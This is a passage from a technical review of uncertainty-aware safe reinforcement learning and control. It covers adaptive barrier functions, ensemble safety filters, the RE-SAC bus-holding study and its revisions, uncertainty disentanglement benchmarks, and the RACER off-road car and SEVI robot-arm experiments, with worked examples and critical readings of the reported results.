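so that the machine approaches the wall more slowly as it gets closer. The setting k determines how fast it may approach. At 10 metres, k = 0.1 allows 1 metre per second, k = 0.5 allows 5 and k = 1 allows 10. A robot that drives at the allowed speed has to brake at a rate of k²h. If its brakes can manage 3 metres per second squared, k = 0.5 is feasible because it requires 2.5. But k = 1 requires 10, and the robot will hit the wall. A low k is feasible here but wastes time, and a suitable value depends on speed, distance and surrounding obstacles.

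*Learning to Refine Input Constrained Control Barrier Functions* (2024) presented an early version of a method that adjusts such settings while the machine is moving. *Learning to Adapt Control Barrier Functions Under Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty* expanded it into OA-CBF (Online Adaptive CBF), which trains four networks on simulated runs. Given the current situation and a candidate setting, each network predicts a normal distribution for a safety loss, where higher is worse, and for the time the machine will spend almost stationary. At each update, OA-CBF samples candidates near the previous setting and applies an epistemic test based on disagreement between the networks and an aleatoric test based on CVaR. Among the candidates that pass both, it chooses the one with the least predicted time almost stationary.

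OA-CBF sets the limit on disagreement by conformal prediction, a statistical method for calibrating thresholds on held-out data. It records the highest disagreement in each of 200,000 held-out simulated trajectories, then sets the limit so that about 95% of them stay below it. A new trajectory from the same distribution will then stay below the limit with probability at least 95%. This avoids having to guess a limit in advance, as EQN required, but it guarantees only a low rate of false alarms. It does not bound how many unfamiliar situations go undetected, since four networks that always agreed would satisfy the guarantee and detect none.

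The aleatoric test uses CVaR at 0.01, which for a loss is the mean of the highest 1% of outcomes. For a normal distribution, this lies 2.67 standard deviations above the overall mean. Suppose the safety threshold is 1. A network that predicts a mean loss of 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.1 gives a CVaR of 0.77, which is acceptable. If another network predicts the same mean with a standard deviation of 0.2, its CVaR is 1.03 and OA-CBF rejects the candidate. If a candidate passes, every network's predicted chance of exceeding the threshold is at most 1%.

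The paper proves that the machine stays safe indefinitely if each chosen setting satisfies the barrier conditions over its prediction horizon and the next update comes before that horizon ends. The networks only predict that a setting will satisfy those conditions, so OA-CBF does not guarantee safety in the real environment. It also does not guarantee that an acceptable setting will always exist. When no candidate passes, it gradually lowers the previous setting to make the machine more cautious, which can also fail. It does not assume a certified backup controller, because designing one can be as hard as the original problem.

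The simulations used 1,000 trials per machine, with 24 to 60 obstacles and different amounts of sensor noise. The table gives the percentage of trials that reached the goal, followed by the percentage that ended in a collision or left the permitted space.

| Machine | Fixed low setting | Fixed high setting | OA-CBF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wheeled robot | 22.7 / 42.9 | 16.7 / 0.3 | 93.6 / 0.0 |
| Quadrotor moving in a plane | 0.0 / 2.6 | 1.6 / 1.3 | 96.7 / 0.0 |
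| Quadrotor moving in 3D | 14.7 / 0.0 | 46.4 / 0.0 | 99.7 / 0.0 |
| Car-like vehicle | 3.6 / 93.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 93.4 / 0.0 |

Most of the other failures with fixed settings occurred because the filter could not find an action that satisfied its conditions. An older adaptive method did almost as well as OA-CBF with the 3D quadrotor, reaching the goal without a collision in 93.1% of trials, but it reached the goal in only 26.1% of trials with the wheeled robot and never with the planar quadrotor.

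In a separate simulation, an aircraft that can cruise and hover had to slow down from 20 metres per second, avoid obstacles and land. OA-CBF kept the settings low while the aircraft was flying fast and raised them as it slowed. The aircraft landed after about 9.95 seconds, compared with 13.45 seconds with the fixed low setting. With the fixed high setting, it crashed.

These are large improvements, but the comparison does not isolate the role of uncertainty, because no tested version leaves out the disagreement test or the CVaR test. For the first three machines, OA-CBF also used a different type of filter from the fixed-setting controllers, which planned several steps ahead. All the tests were simulations.

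### UPSi: staying where the model is reliable

*Uncertainty-Aware Predictive Safety Filters for Probabilistic Neural Network Dynamics* (Frauenknecht, Kesper and colleagues, 2026) combines a safety filter, UPSi, with an ensemble like RAZER's. When an ordinary reinforcement learning agent proposes an action, UPSi looks for a plan that meets three conditions and whose first action is as close as possible to the proposed one. Every state the plan could lead to must satisfy the safety constraints. The plan must also stay where the ensemble's predictions are reliable, and it must end in a terminal set, where a known controller can keep the machine safe from then on.

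The last condition is the certainty constraint. For one dimension of the state, UPSi calculates

certainty = aleatoric variance / (aleatoric variance + epistemic variance)

and averages this over all dimensions. The result must be at least ξ, which was 0.7 or 0.9 in the experiments. In the example of the edge, spreads of 0.5 metres each give a certainty of 0.5, so UPSi would reject a plan that RAZER accepts. At ξ = 0.9, the epistemic spread can be at most a third of the aleatoric spread.

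Because certainty is a ratio, the permitted disagreement grows with the noise. A robot with almost no noise may fail the test because of a trivial disagreement, while one with a noise of 3 metres per step passes with a disagreement of 1 metre. Like EQN's epistemic check, the certainty score does not measure disagreement about spread.

For plans that pass, UPSi ignores the epistemic part and works out which states the noise could lead to. It surrounds the planned trajectory with a tube of ellipsoids that widens at each step. The tube allows for earlier noise that the motion has amplified, new noise, and the error from approximating curved dynamics by straight lines. Frauenknecht and colleagues prove that the tube contains every state the machine can reach, under these assumptions:

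- the noise has a known bound;
- no member predicts less noise than there really is;
- the average prediction has no systematic error where certainty is high;
- the dynamics are smooth, with known limits on how quickly they and the noise change.

RAZER limits a probability, whereas this result covers every possible outcome. To prove that the machine never breaks a constraint, Frauenknecht and colleagues also assume that a safe starting controller exists, that the filter has a valid plan at the start, that the model never gets worse where it is already reliable, and that the terminal set and the tubes behave well when the filter replans.

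A lot depends on the assumption about systematic error, and a high certainty score does not guarantee that the assumption holds. Suppose the noise is 3 metres per step and the model has a constant error of 1 metre per step in one direction. After nine steps, the noise adds up to a spread of 3 × √9 = 9 metres. The constant error also adds up to 9 metres, and the tube does not allow for it.

Frauenknecht and colleagues checked the tube on Cartpole, the pole-balancing task, using a well-trained model and supplying the noise bound and smoothness limits. Every state in 100,000 simulated runs stayed within the predicted tube.

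The version tested during learning is simpler and does not keep the formal guarantees. It leaves out the allowance for curved dynamics, checks certainty only along the planned trajectory, and replaces hard constraints with heavy penalties. The tube covered 95% of the predicted distribution for Cartpole but only 40% for a simulated drone. If the filter cannot find a valid plan, it continues with the last valid one. When that plan runs out, it lets the agent's action through unchecked.

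UPSi was compared with XMPSC, a 2024 filter that also uses an ensemble but does not check certainty. Over eight training runs per task, agents trained with UPSi committed fewer constraint violations on all three tasks, most clearly on Cartpole and the drone, and earned similar returns. The table shows how the filters behaved, with ranges across runs.

| | Pendulum | Cartpole | Drone |
|---|---|---|---|
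| Training steps without a valid plan, UPSi | 0.04% | 0.75% | 0.42% |
| Training steps without a valid plan, XMPSC | 0.56% | 7.15% | 0.65% |
| Actions changed in evaluation, UPSi | 11–52% | 46–96% | 81–100% |
| Actions changed in evaluation, XMPSC | 0–50% | 0–80% | 0–39% |
| Computing time per action, UPSi | 0.04–0.10 s | 0.27–1.7 s | 10–26 s |

UPSi intervened more often and still found valid plans more often. Frauenknecht and colleagues attribute its advantage to the certainty constraint, which stops the filter from relying on predictions outside the data. This is plausible, but the two filters also differ in how they calculate reachable states, and no test removed only the certainty constraint. UPSi takes ten seconds or more to compute each action, which is too slow for a real drone.

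## RE-SAC: when noise is mistaken for missing data

EQN, 1R2R and UPSi all treat disagreement among ensemble members as a sign of missing data. But disagreement also grows with noise in the data the agent already has, so an agent that penalises disagreement may avoid situations it knows well. In *RE-SAC*, Zhang and Zheng (2026) proposed that this is why standard agents fail at controlling buses in heavy traffic, and designed a controller that treats noise and missing data separately. The first version, from March 2026, reported that the separation worked. The October version withdrew that claim because new experiments pointed to a different cause.

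### Why noise increases disagreement

If an agent averages n independent samples with standard deviation σ, the standard error of the average is σ/√n. The error is 1 after 100 samples with σ = 10, and also after a single sample with σ = 1. Ensemble members drawn from the Bayesian posterior for the mean, with known noise and a flat prior, would disagree equally in both cases.

This disagreement is epistemic uncertainty. Even after 100 tries, the agent knows the mean of the noisy action only to within about 1, and more data would narrow the range. But the disagreement doesn't measure how much data the agent has. Halving the error takes 300 more samples of the noisy action but only three more of the quiet one. A fallback that takes over above a fixed level of disagreement would treat both actions as equally unfamiliar.

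| | 100 samples, noise 10 | 1 sample, noise 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard error of the mean | 1 | 1 |
| Standard deviation of the next outcome | 10.05 | 1.41 |
| UPSi's certainty score | 0.99 | 0.50 |
| Replay priority of Carrasco-Davis and colleagues | 0.005 | 0.35 |

The last two rows distinguish the actions because both measures depend on the ratio of the epistemic variance, σ²/n, to the aleatoric variance, σ². In that ratio σ² cancels and leaves 1/n, which depends only on the amount of data. An agent that needs a cautious estimate of the mean return should use σ/√n, while one that needs to recognise unfamiliar situations should use 1/n.

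Training can also cause disagreement that more data will not remove. Suppose the members see different samples, each with standard deviation σ, and each member moves its estimate a fraction η of the way towards every new sample. Their estimates keep fluctuating with variance ησ²/(2 − η). With η = 0.01 and σ = 10, the standard deviation of each estimate stays at about 0.7 however long training lasts. Zhang and Zheng acknowledged in March that members might disagree even with unlimited data, and relied on slowly changing target networks to reduce this disagreement.

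### How learning targets distort disagreement

Shared training targets hide uncertainty about later states, as the comparison of UA-DQN and EQN showed. Many algorithms also make the shared target pessimistic, for example by using the lowest estimate from any ensemble member.

Ghasemipour, Gu and Nachum (2022), in *Why So Pessimistic?*, showed that shared pessimistic targets can make an agent optimistic, because training a network on one input also changes its predictions for others. Suppose the members' estimates have a spread of 1 at state A and 4 at state B, and that lowering the estimate at B by 1 raises the estimate at A by 0.4. A shared target that subtracts the spread lowers the estimate at B by 4, which raises the estimate at A by 1.6. The penalty at A is only 1, so the estimate there ends up 0.6 too high. If each member keeps its own targets and the agent subtracts the spread only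 at the end, the errors combine to a spread of √(1² + 1.6²) ≈ 1.9 at A. A spread cannot be negative, so subtracting it never raises the estimate.

Ghasemipour and colleagues proved this for infinitely wide networks, then simulated 1,000 small datasets with linear models. Shared targets produced an optimistic bonus in 221 of them. Their offline algorithm, MSG, uses completely separate networks and targets, and it clearly outperformed earlier methods at steering a simulated four-legged robot through mazes. Ensembles that reduce computation by sharing some of it among members did not match MSG. The same shortfall may affect agents whose ensemble members share lower layers, such as the driving agent of Abouelazm and colleagues.

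The more common problem is too much pessimism. The lowest of ten draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.54 standard deviations below the mean. If the standard deviation across the ensemble members stayed at 1, using the shared minimum would lower every target by about 1.5. With a discount factor of 0.99, these reductions would add up over many steps and lower the values by about 150. Noise increases the standard deviation, so a noisy environment can make the agent far too pessimistic even where it has plenty of data.

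Ensemble penalties can still help where there is little noise. In *Reducing Overestimation by Measuring Critic Disagreement in Multi-Critics Architectures*, Soffair and Katz (2026) subtracted a multiple of the members' standard deviation from a target that was already the minimum. On six simulated robot tasks, this raised the average return of two standard algorithms by 18.5% and 18.8%. These figures somewhat overstate the gains because they use the best of four penalty sizes and each run's best scores. The robots' movements follow fixed equations, so the results do not show how the penalty would work in traffic.

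### RE-SAC's two penalties

A late bus finds more passengers waiting, spends longer at the stop and falls further behind, while the bus behind it has fewer passengers and catches up. To prevent this bunching, a controller can hold a bus at a stop for a short time. Zhang and Zheng train such a controller with soft actor-critic (SAC), the algorithm that 1R2R also uses, and an ensemble of value networks, or critics. The March version defines the target for a critic as

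target = r + γ [V(s′) − λ_E × variance across members − κ]

where r is the reward, V(s′) is the estimated value of the next state, and λ_E sets the strength of the epistemic penalty. The aleatoric penalty is

κ = λ_A × sum of the absolute values of the critic's weights

The argument for κ comes from robust planning. If a value function changes by at most L when the state moves by one unit, and noise can shift the next states by δ units on average, then the mean value can fall by at most δL. A network with small weights has a small L, so it reacts less to noise. The March version also adds the sum of the weights to the training loss, which keeps them small.

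κ is only loosely connected to L. L is at most the product of the layers' norms, which measure how much each layer can amplify a change, whereas κ uses a sum. A network with two layers, each with a single weight of 10, can amplify a change by a factor of 100, but its weights add up to only 20. The March appendix calls κ a conservative approximation, but in this example it would be too small.

Subtracting κ from the targets also does not make the agent avoid noisy actions. In a task that continues regardless of what the agent does, the subtraction lowers every value by γκ/(1 − γ), or 99κ at γ = 0.99, and leaves the ranking of actions unchanged. The ensemble penalty can change the ranking, contrary to the March appendix, because some actions lead to states with more ensemble disagreement than others. Otherwise, the penalty could not keep the agent away from gaps in its data.

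### What the machine-checked proof covers

Zhang and Zheng used the proof checker Lean to verify that these updates converge when the sets of states and actions are finite and both penalties stay fixed during an update. Fixed penalties cancel when one compares two candidate value functions, so each update multiplies the largest gap between the two functions by at most γ, as in the convergence result of Bellemare and colleagues.

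In practice, the penalties stay fixed because the algorithm calculates them from frozen copies of the networks.

A penalty that depends on the current value function can prevent convergence. In a problem with one state, one action and a negative value q, subtracting a penalty of λ|q| changes the update from γq to γq − λ|q| = (γ + λ)q. With γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.02, a gap of 10 grows to 10.1. With λ = 0.005, it shrinks to 9.95. The March version calls frozen penalties a necessary condition, but the counterexample shows only that some value-dependent penalties prevent convergence.

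The proof also assumes that the penalties are fixed. In practice they change as training continues, and Zhang and Zheng do not claim that the whole process converges. The proof does not address whether the penalties measure noise and missing data.

### Results on a simulated bus line

The simulated line has 22 stops and runs in both directions from 6:00 to 19:00, with a bus leaving each terminal every six minutes. Passengers arrive at random and travel speeds vary with a standard deviation of 1.5 metres per second. At each stop, the agent receives information that includes the time gaps to the buses ahead and behind, and it sets how long the bus waits. The reward is highest when the gaps are even. In the table, rewards are in millions and values closer to zero are better. The October figures for the learning agents are averages over three training runs, with standard deviations.

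| Controller | March | October |
|---|---|---|
| RE-SAC, 10 members | about −0.4 | −0.435 ± 0.016 |
| SAC | −0.55 | −0.504 ± 0.030 |
| "Aleatoric-Only" | about −0.55 | −0.519 ± 0.019 |
| "Epistemic-Only" | −1.2 | −0.926 ± 0.170 |
| Simple holding rule | | −0.437 |
| No holding | | −0.841 |

The additional runs narrowed the gaps but did not change the ranking. "Epistemic-Only", which penalises disagreement without the weight term, still did worse than letting every bus leave immediately, and its value estimates fell below minus one million. Zhang and Zheng at first took this collapse as evidence that the ensemble had treated noise as missing data and that the weight term prevented this. "Aleatoric-Only" removed the penalties on disagreement and one other training term but kept all ten critics, so its result does not show what happens without an ensemble.

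In March, ensembles of forty members did slightly worse than those of five to twenty. In October, ensembles of ten and twenty scored about the same (−0.435 and −0.434), and those of forty again did slightly worse (−0.458). Ensembles of five scored only −0.569, with a standard deviation of 0.217 across runs, so small ensembles were unreliable.

The simple holding rule needs no learning. It holds a bus for half the difference between the gap behind and the gap ahead, up to a minute. If the gap is 400 seconds behind and 300 ahead, it holds the bus for 50 seconds. In one simulated day it scored −0.437, almost the same as RE-SAC, so RE-SAC's advantage over SAC does not make it a better controller than this simple formula. The rule reduced the share of decisions with bunched buses from 13.4% to 0.7%, but it increased the average time on board from 10.9 to 12.2 minutes and shortened the average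 wait by only 0.14 minutes.

### What changed in October

The October version describes the implementation differently from the March formulas. The policy maximises the ensemble members' mean value minus two standard deviations, and the critics' training loss penalises disagreement. On the bus line, the weight term is added to the target, so it is a bonus rather than a penalty.

Zhang and Zheng also ran new comparisons on a noisy bus line, with ten critics and three training runs for each version. When they replaced the shared minimum in the targets with the shared mean, the reward improved in every run and the bias of the value estimates went from −673 to +16. In a separate comparison, removing the weight term from the full method improved its performance in every run. The collapse of "Epistemic-Only" in the older experiments had suggested the opposite, but those experiments used a different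 implementation. Zhang and Zheng conclude that the evidence supports an underestimation effect, "not a demonstrated dual-uncertainty decomposition".

The new explanation fits the statistics of disagreement. Noise increases the spread among critics, which lowers their minimum and makes the targets too low. The mean does not have this downward bias. However, these experiments did not measure how much of the spread came from noise, and Zhang and Zheng warn that averaging can cause overestimation. The improvement on the bus line came from removing a source of pessimism rather than from adding a second penalty.

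A test on simulated robots is also evidence against the weight term. Zhang and Zheng added noise to the observations and rewards during training and compared a version with neither penalty to one with both. In this implementation the weight term was subtracted. The version with both penalties did worse on all four robots, with returns of 567 instead of 2,700 on the four-legged Ant and 8 instead of 281 on Hopper. Because the test changed both penalties at once, it does not show which one lowered the returns.

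In the same experiments, whether shared or separate targets worked better depended on the task. With fully separate targets, the agent failed on Ant in all five runs, scoring −11 on average compared with 14,045 for shared targets. On HalfCheetah, separate targets scored 16,609 and shared ones 4,199. Ghasemipour and colleagues had strong evidence for separate targets in offline learning, but that advantage does not carry over to every agent that learns online.

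### Does the weight penalty measure noise?

κ is a single number for the whole network at any moment, so a stop with unpredictable traffic gets the same penalty as a stop without it. κ is also positive in an environment with no randomness, as long as the network has nonzero weights. The March version argued that κ must be separate from epistemic uncertainty because it depends only on the weights and not on the amount of data in a given state. For the same reason, κ cannot measure how noisy a state is. Penalising large weights may make learning more stable, but it does not estimate aleatoric uncertainty.

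The March version also reported up to 62% lower error in value estimates for rare traffic situations, with an average error of 1,647 for RE-SAC and 4,343 for SAC. To get these figures, Zhang and Zheng compared every member's prediction with the actual return and kept the closest one for each state. This favours large ensembles. If ten members make independent, normally distributed errors of the same size, the closest of their predictions has an average error about 86% smaller than a typical member's, even though all ten are equally accurate. A working controller cannot pick the closest prediction because it does not know the return in advance.

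They also rescaled each algorithm's predictions to match the mean and spread of the real returns. This hides uniform underestimation, the problem RE-SAC is meant to solve. The October version calls the result a favourable diagnostic of what the ensemble can represent, not proof that its values are accurate. It also reports that, on the simulated robots, the error of the members' average prediction was 49.1 for the main RE-SAC configuration, 43.0 for SAC and 25.0 for an older RE-SAC configuration, each from a single training run.

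### Can any method separate the two?

Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024) tested the separation more directly, on image classifiers. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* evaluated 19 methods, most of them on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. For the twelve methods that allow a split by entropy, the rank correlation between the aleatoric and epistemic estimates was at least 0.78. Some correlation is unavoidable because ambiguous images are also rarer in the dataset, but they estimated that this accounts for a correlation of at most 0.45. They separated the two uncertainties better by using unrelated estimators. The correlation was only 0.15 between an estimator designed to detect unfamiliar images and the uncertainty of an ordinary classifier.

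de Jong, Sburlea and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Orthogonality as the Blind-Spot of Uncertainty Disentanglement*, object that correlation is the wrong test. If hard images really are both ambiguous and unfamiliar, accurate estimates have to be correlated. Instead, they change one source of uncertainty at a time. Training on more data should lower the epistemic estimate and leave the aleatoric one alone, while shuffling labels should raise only the aleatoric estimate.

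No method passed both tests completely. Ensembles with the entropy split came closest, but their aleatoric estimates changed with the amount of data. A 2026 revision adds an ensemble trained on ImageNet, and only its epistemic estimates passed. The other approach, which measures epistemic uncertainty by the variance of the members' means, reacted strongly to label noise. That result is more relevant to RE-SAC because this approach is closer to what most reinforcement learning ensembles do.

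A possible explanation is statistical. With 100 labels, the standard error of an estimated class frequency is 3 percentage points if the true frequency is 10%, and 5 points if it is 50%. A variance-based estimate should therefore rise with noise, so failing de Jong and colleagues' test does not prove it wrong. The entropy-based measure is about 1/(2n), or 0.005 nats, in both cases, because it measures the error relative to the noise. In this simple case it tracks the amount of data, which is the behavior that scores well on the test.

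*Position*, which appeared in November 2026, repeats the noise test on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, by swapping up to half of the cat and dog labels. The aleatoric estimates rise and accuracy falls, but the positive correlation between aleatoric and epistemic estimates across images stays almost the same. This suggests that label noise does not cause the correlation. By de Jong and colleagues' argument, however, the correlation alone does not show that the estimates are wrong.

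The distinction also depends on definitions, which *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* (2023) traces to what one counts as knowledge. Young extends the hidden-bit example to cases where informative observations are rare instead of absent. If one observation in 1,000 is informative, and each informative one indicates the bit correctly 90% of the time, Young's bound implies that at least a quarter of the original epistemic uncertainty remains after 780 observations. Similarly, a bus controller with a huge log of normal traffic can remain uncertain about severe bunching because the log contains few examples of it.

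New data can even increase epistemic uncertainty as Young measures it. Suppose a hidden bit and a future outcome are independent coin flips, so knowing the bit does not help predict the outcome. If a sensor then reveals only whether the two match, the bit determines the outcome. While the bit stays hidden, the outcome is as hard to predict as before, but its uncertainty has changed from aleatoric to epistemic.

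### Using randomness instead of disagreement

*Stochastic Actor-Critic*, from January 2026, bases its pessimism on aleatoric uncertainty. This pessimism is meant to prevent overestimation, which occurs because a policy favours actions whose estimated values are too high. If two actions are both worth 0 and their estimates have independent errors with standard deviation 1, the higher estimate averages 0.56.

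The algorithm, STAC, has a single critic that predicts a mean μ and a standard deviation σ. Leaving out the bonus for random behaviour that it inherits from SAC, its target is

r + γ [μ(s′, a′) − βσ(s′, a′)]

Here σ measures only the randomness in one step. If an action always gives a reward of 1 and leads to a state whose return is 10 or −10 with equal chance, an ordinary return distribution is wide. But STAC replaces the later return with its mean, 0, so the one-step distribution has no spread.

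*Stochastic Actor-Critic* argues against basing pessimism on missing data, because an agent should visit unfamiliar states to learn about them. That makes sense in a simulator but is risky on a machine that can break. The paper reports that its single critic controls overestimation and performs competitively with less computation, and that the agent becomes risk-averse in random environments.

RE-SAC defines aleatoric uncertainty unusually broadly. The definition includes variation in the targets caused by policy changes and critic errors, which can occur even in a deterministic environment. Much of that variation would disappear if training stabilized, so it would not count as aleatoric under the definitions used for EQN or SENTINEL.

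STAC's penalty also does not shrink as data accumulate. With a noise standard deviation of 10 and β = 0.5, it subtracts 5 however often the agent has tried the action, whereas the standard error after 100 tries is 1. If pessimism about noisy states is what harms bus control, STAC could have the same problem, but Zhang and Zheng did not include it in their comparisons.

### A safety critic that estimates coverage

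Another way to avoid excessive pessimism is to be pessimistic mainly where data are scarce. A safety critic predicts the future cost of an action, such as the cost of entering a hazardous area, and the agent tries to keep that cost below a limit. Conservative critics raise their predictions as a precaution, but if they do so almost everywhere, the agent can no longer tell which direction leads away from danger.

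*Safe But Not Sorry* (Bethell, Gerasimou and colleagues, 2026) proposes the Uncertain Safety Critic (USC), which raises costs more where the critic is uncertain. USC has no ensemble. Its uncertainty score measures how much the prediction for an action depends on parameters that the other samples in a training batch barely constrain. The formula uses the critic's gradients but not the spread of the observed costs. For an action that shares no parameters with others and appears n times in the batch, the score is about 1/n, or 0.01 for 100 samples and 1 for a single sample. In this simple case, the score depends on how much data there is, not on how noisy the costs are.

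USC doubles the weight of the penalty if the predicted cost is above the batch average. It also adjusts the predicted costs of the most uncertain actions towards those of similar, less uncertain actions. The table shows mean reward followed by mean cost in four of the six test tasks.

| Task | No safety critic | Ordinary critic | Conservative critic | USC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CarGoal2 | 8.74 / 5.36 | 7.54 / 5.65 | 8.65 / 5.28 | 8.84 / 5.05 |
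| CarButton1 | 6.20 / 9.50 | 5.12 / 5.96 | 5.48 / 5.57 | 6.38 / 6.01 |
| CarButton2 | 7.51 / 10.30 | 2.48 / 4.04 | 6.45 / 6.49 | 7.69 / 6.32 |
| FetchReach | −4.36 / 8.19 | 1.98 / 3.18 | −1.53 / 3.91 | 3.92 / 3.20 |

The abstract reports about 40% fewer safety violations. In the text, this figure refers to CarButton1, where the cost is 37% lower than without any safety critic. The other two safety critics had slightly lower costs than USC on that task. USC's more consistent advantage is a higher reward at a similar cost. Each task has a listed value that appears to be its cost limit. If it is, USC's average cost exceeded the limit in four of the six tasks.

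On CarGoal2, Bethell and colleagues also compared the critics' predictions with a map of the true hazards. USC's error in the direction and steepness of the predicted cost was 0.10, compared with 0.58 for the ordinary critic and 1.95 for the conservative one. This supports the idea that concentrating pessimism keeps the predictions informative. However, they did not vary the noise while holding the amount of data fixed, so the results do not show whether USC avoids mistaking noise for missing data, the problem RE-SAC was designed to solve.

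## RACER and SEVI: tests on physical robots

Most of the agents described so far were tested only in simulators, where the ground and motors follow equations that a designer wrote. Two systems have used estimates of epistemic uncertainty while a physical robot learned. RACER (2024) used an ensemble to train a small car to drive fast off-road. SEVI (October 2026) trained a robot arm to insert a USB connector, estimating uncertainty with a single network instead of an ensemble.

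### Why a learning car fails

Stachowicz and Levine attribute most failures during training to missing data and most later failures to chance, because the policy keeps changing during training. A car that is learning to drive faster keeps reaching speeds and slopes for which it has little data, and its critics may not yet predict that it can roll over there. Once the policy settles, the range of situations the car meets settles too, and it accumulates data about them.

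This argument rests partly on a broad definition of epistemic uncertainty. Stachowicz and Levine include any error about recent data that the networks have not yet fitted, and such errors are bound to be large during training. There is also an exception to the argument, because a settled policy that seldom rolls over can remain uncertain about rollovers, like a bus controller with few records of severe bunching.

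### RACER's critics and its moving speed limit

RACER has an actor, which chooses actions, and an ensemble of critics, which predict returns. Training repeats these steps:

1. Each critic predicts a histogram of returns, as C51 does, and learns from its own targets.
2. An extra term in the training loss raises the entropy of the histograms for actions beyond the current speed limit and lowers it for actions within the limit.
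3. The algorithm averages the critics' histograms into one and calculates its CVaR.
4. The actor's weights move in the direction that raises this CVaR.
5. The speed limit moves in the direction that raises it too.

RACER's risk is pooled because step 3 applies CVaR to the mixture. (Stachowicz and Levine write the level for the worst tenth of returns as 0.9, which is α = 0.1 here.) Suppose a normal drive returns 100 and a rollover returns 0. Four of five critics assign a rollover zero probability, and the fifth assigns it 50%. The pooled probability is 10%, so the mean is still 90 but CVaR at 0.1 is 0. Averaging the critics' separate CVaRs would give 80. Stachowicz and Levine show a similar simulated rollover, in which only one critic predicted the danger and the mean return stayed high while the CVaR fell sharply.

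The paper's appendix also gives a case in which pooling the critics' distributions produces the same score as averaging their CVaRs, even though the critics disagree by 10 about the worst outcome. At α = 0.5, one critic predicts a return of 5 or 10 with equal probability, and another predicts −5 or 10. The worst half of the mixture is 5 and −5, which average 0. The critics' own CVaRs are also 5 and −5, so their average is 0 too. In random mixtures of normal distributions, however, the gap between the two scores grew steadily with the disagreement about the tails.

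RACER combines the ensemble with a second way to represent missing data, the entropy term in step 2. This term adapts an idea from CQL, but widens the predicted distributions for untested actions instead of lowering their means. The wider distributions reduce the CVaR of those actions even if all the critics agree.

The same term can make the critics underestimate real randomness. Its two halves nearly cancel when the actor proposes a speed within the limit, but when the actor proposes a higher speed, the term pushes the critics towards certainty about the outcome of driving at the limit. The loss, as printed, gives this push the same weight as the fit to the data. If driving at the limit has a 10% chance of a rollover, the prediction that minimises the loss is about 2%. Stachowicz and Levine do not discuss this effect, which would matter most early in training, when the limit is tight.

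The limit itself is a smooth clipping function:

speed = η tanh((a − μ)/η) + μ

Here a is the speed the actor proposes, μ is the midpoint of the permitted range and η is half its width. With a range of 0 to 2 metres per second, a proposal of 3 becomes 1.96 and a proposal of 1 stays at 1. If the upper limit rises to 4, the proposal of 3 becomes 2.92. Because the function is smooth, the algorithm can calculate whether a slightly higher limit would raise the CVaR. It does if the critics predict higher returns at higher speed with little uncertainty. If their predictions are uncertain, the worst tenth of the predicted returns gets worse and the limit does not change. The method therefore needs to start from a cautious range of actions, such as low speeds for a car.

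### Twenty minutes on a real course

The one-tenth-scale car drove a figure-eight course outdoors, marked by checkpoints, and received reward for its speed towards the next checkpoint. Its inputs were its velocity, inertial measurements and the directions of the next two checkpoints, computed from GPS. Stachowicz and Levine compared RACER with the SAC agent of FastRLAP, an earlier driving system. Their learning curves cover about 1,200 seconds of driving.

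| | SAC | RACER |
|---|---|---|
| Failures during training | 4 | 2 |
| Failures above 2 m/s | 2 | 0 |
| Lap time | 5.9 s | 5.2 s |
| Speed | 2.92 m/s | 3.32 m/s |

RACER was 14% faster, and both of its failures happened at low speed, where they do less damage. Stachowicz and Levine write in the introduction of cutting failures "by more than half", but their table shows exactly half. The counts are also too small to establish a difference. If both agents failed at the same rate, RACER would have two or fewer of the six failures about a third of the time. RACER had no high-speed failures and SAC had two, but a count of zero is statistically compatible with a true average of up to three. The paper does not state how many times each agent was trained on the car.

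The trial showed, as a simulation could not, that RACER can learn a fast policy in about twenty minutes on real ground, using real sensors and no model of the tyres or the soil. But the physical car was not tested with a version that lacked the epistemic part, so the evidence for that part comes from simulation.

### Which parts of RACER prevent failures

The simulated tests used five training runs of 250,000 steps per agent. Two tasks use a car on flat or bumpy ground, and the third uses the running robot HalfCheetah, which must stay upright. The table shows failures during training, followed by final speed in metres per second. WCSAC is an earlier agent that maximises CVaR but has a Gaussian critic and accounts for only aleatoric uncertainty.

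| Agent | Flat ground | Bumpy ground | HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 287 / 5.87 | 363 / 4.23 | 152 / 7.67 |
| SAC with a safety critic | 245 / 5.91 | 265 / 3.99 | 63 / 5.12 |
| WCSAC | 253 / 2.33 | 445 / 3.85 | 14 / 0.03 |
| RACER | 69 / 6.81 | 100 / 4.59 | 11 / 9.61 |
| RACER without the epistemic part | 122 / 6.10 | 165 / 4.60 | 23 / 9.49 |
| RACER without the moving limit | 108 / 6.92 | 152 / 4.67 | 26 / 9.35 |

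Removing the epistemic part raised failures by 77% on flat ground and 65% on bumpy ground, differences far larger than the variation between runs. On HalfCheetah the difference could be chance. The driving results are good evidence that missing data cause many failures during training, but they don't show that missing data cause most of them, because the version without the epistemic part still achieved about three quarters of RACER's reduction in failures relative to SAC on the two driving tasks. That version still had CVaR and the moving limit, which itself guards against unfamiliar speeds. The test removed the ensemble and the entropy term together, so their separate contributions are unknown.

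The version without the moving limit ended up about as fast as the full version but had many more failures early in training. This fits the view that untested actions are the main danger at that stage.

Stachowicz and Levine also varied the level of caution. At α = 0.1, the car was both faster and safer than a risk-neutral one. They suggest that an agent with fewer crashes in its data can devote more of its network to predicting normal driving. At 0.05 and below, the car's speed dropped markedly. On HalfCheetah, a planner called MPPI failed once, against RACER's 11 failures. MPPI's listed speed and standard deviation are identical to RACER's, which looks like a copying error.

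### Evidential learning: one network instead of several

An ensemble has to evaluate every member before each action. Evidential learning trains a single network to output a distribution over possible predictions, including how much evidence supports them. *Deep Evidential Regression*, from 2019, developed the version for numerical predictions that Shithil and Liu (2026), in *SEVI*, apply to a robot arm. The network outputs four numbers: a best estimate m, the strength of the evidence for it, ν, and two numbers a and b that describe the noise. From these,

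aleatoric variance = b / (a − 1)

epistemic variance = b / (ν(a − 1))

With a = 3 and b = 4, the aleatoric variance is 2. If ν is 10, the epistemic variance is 0.2, as if the network had averaged ten noisy observations. If ν is 0.5, the epistemic variance is 4.

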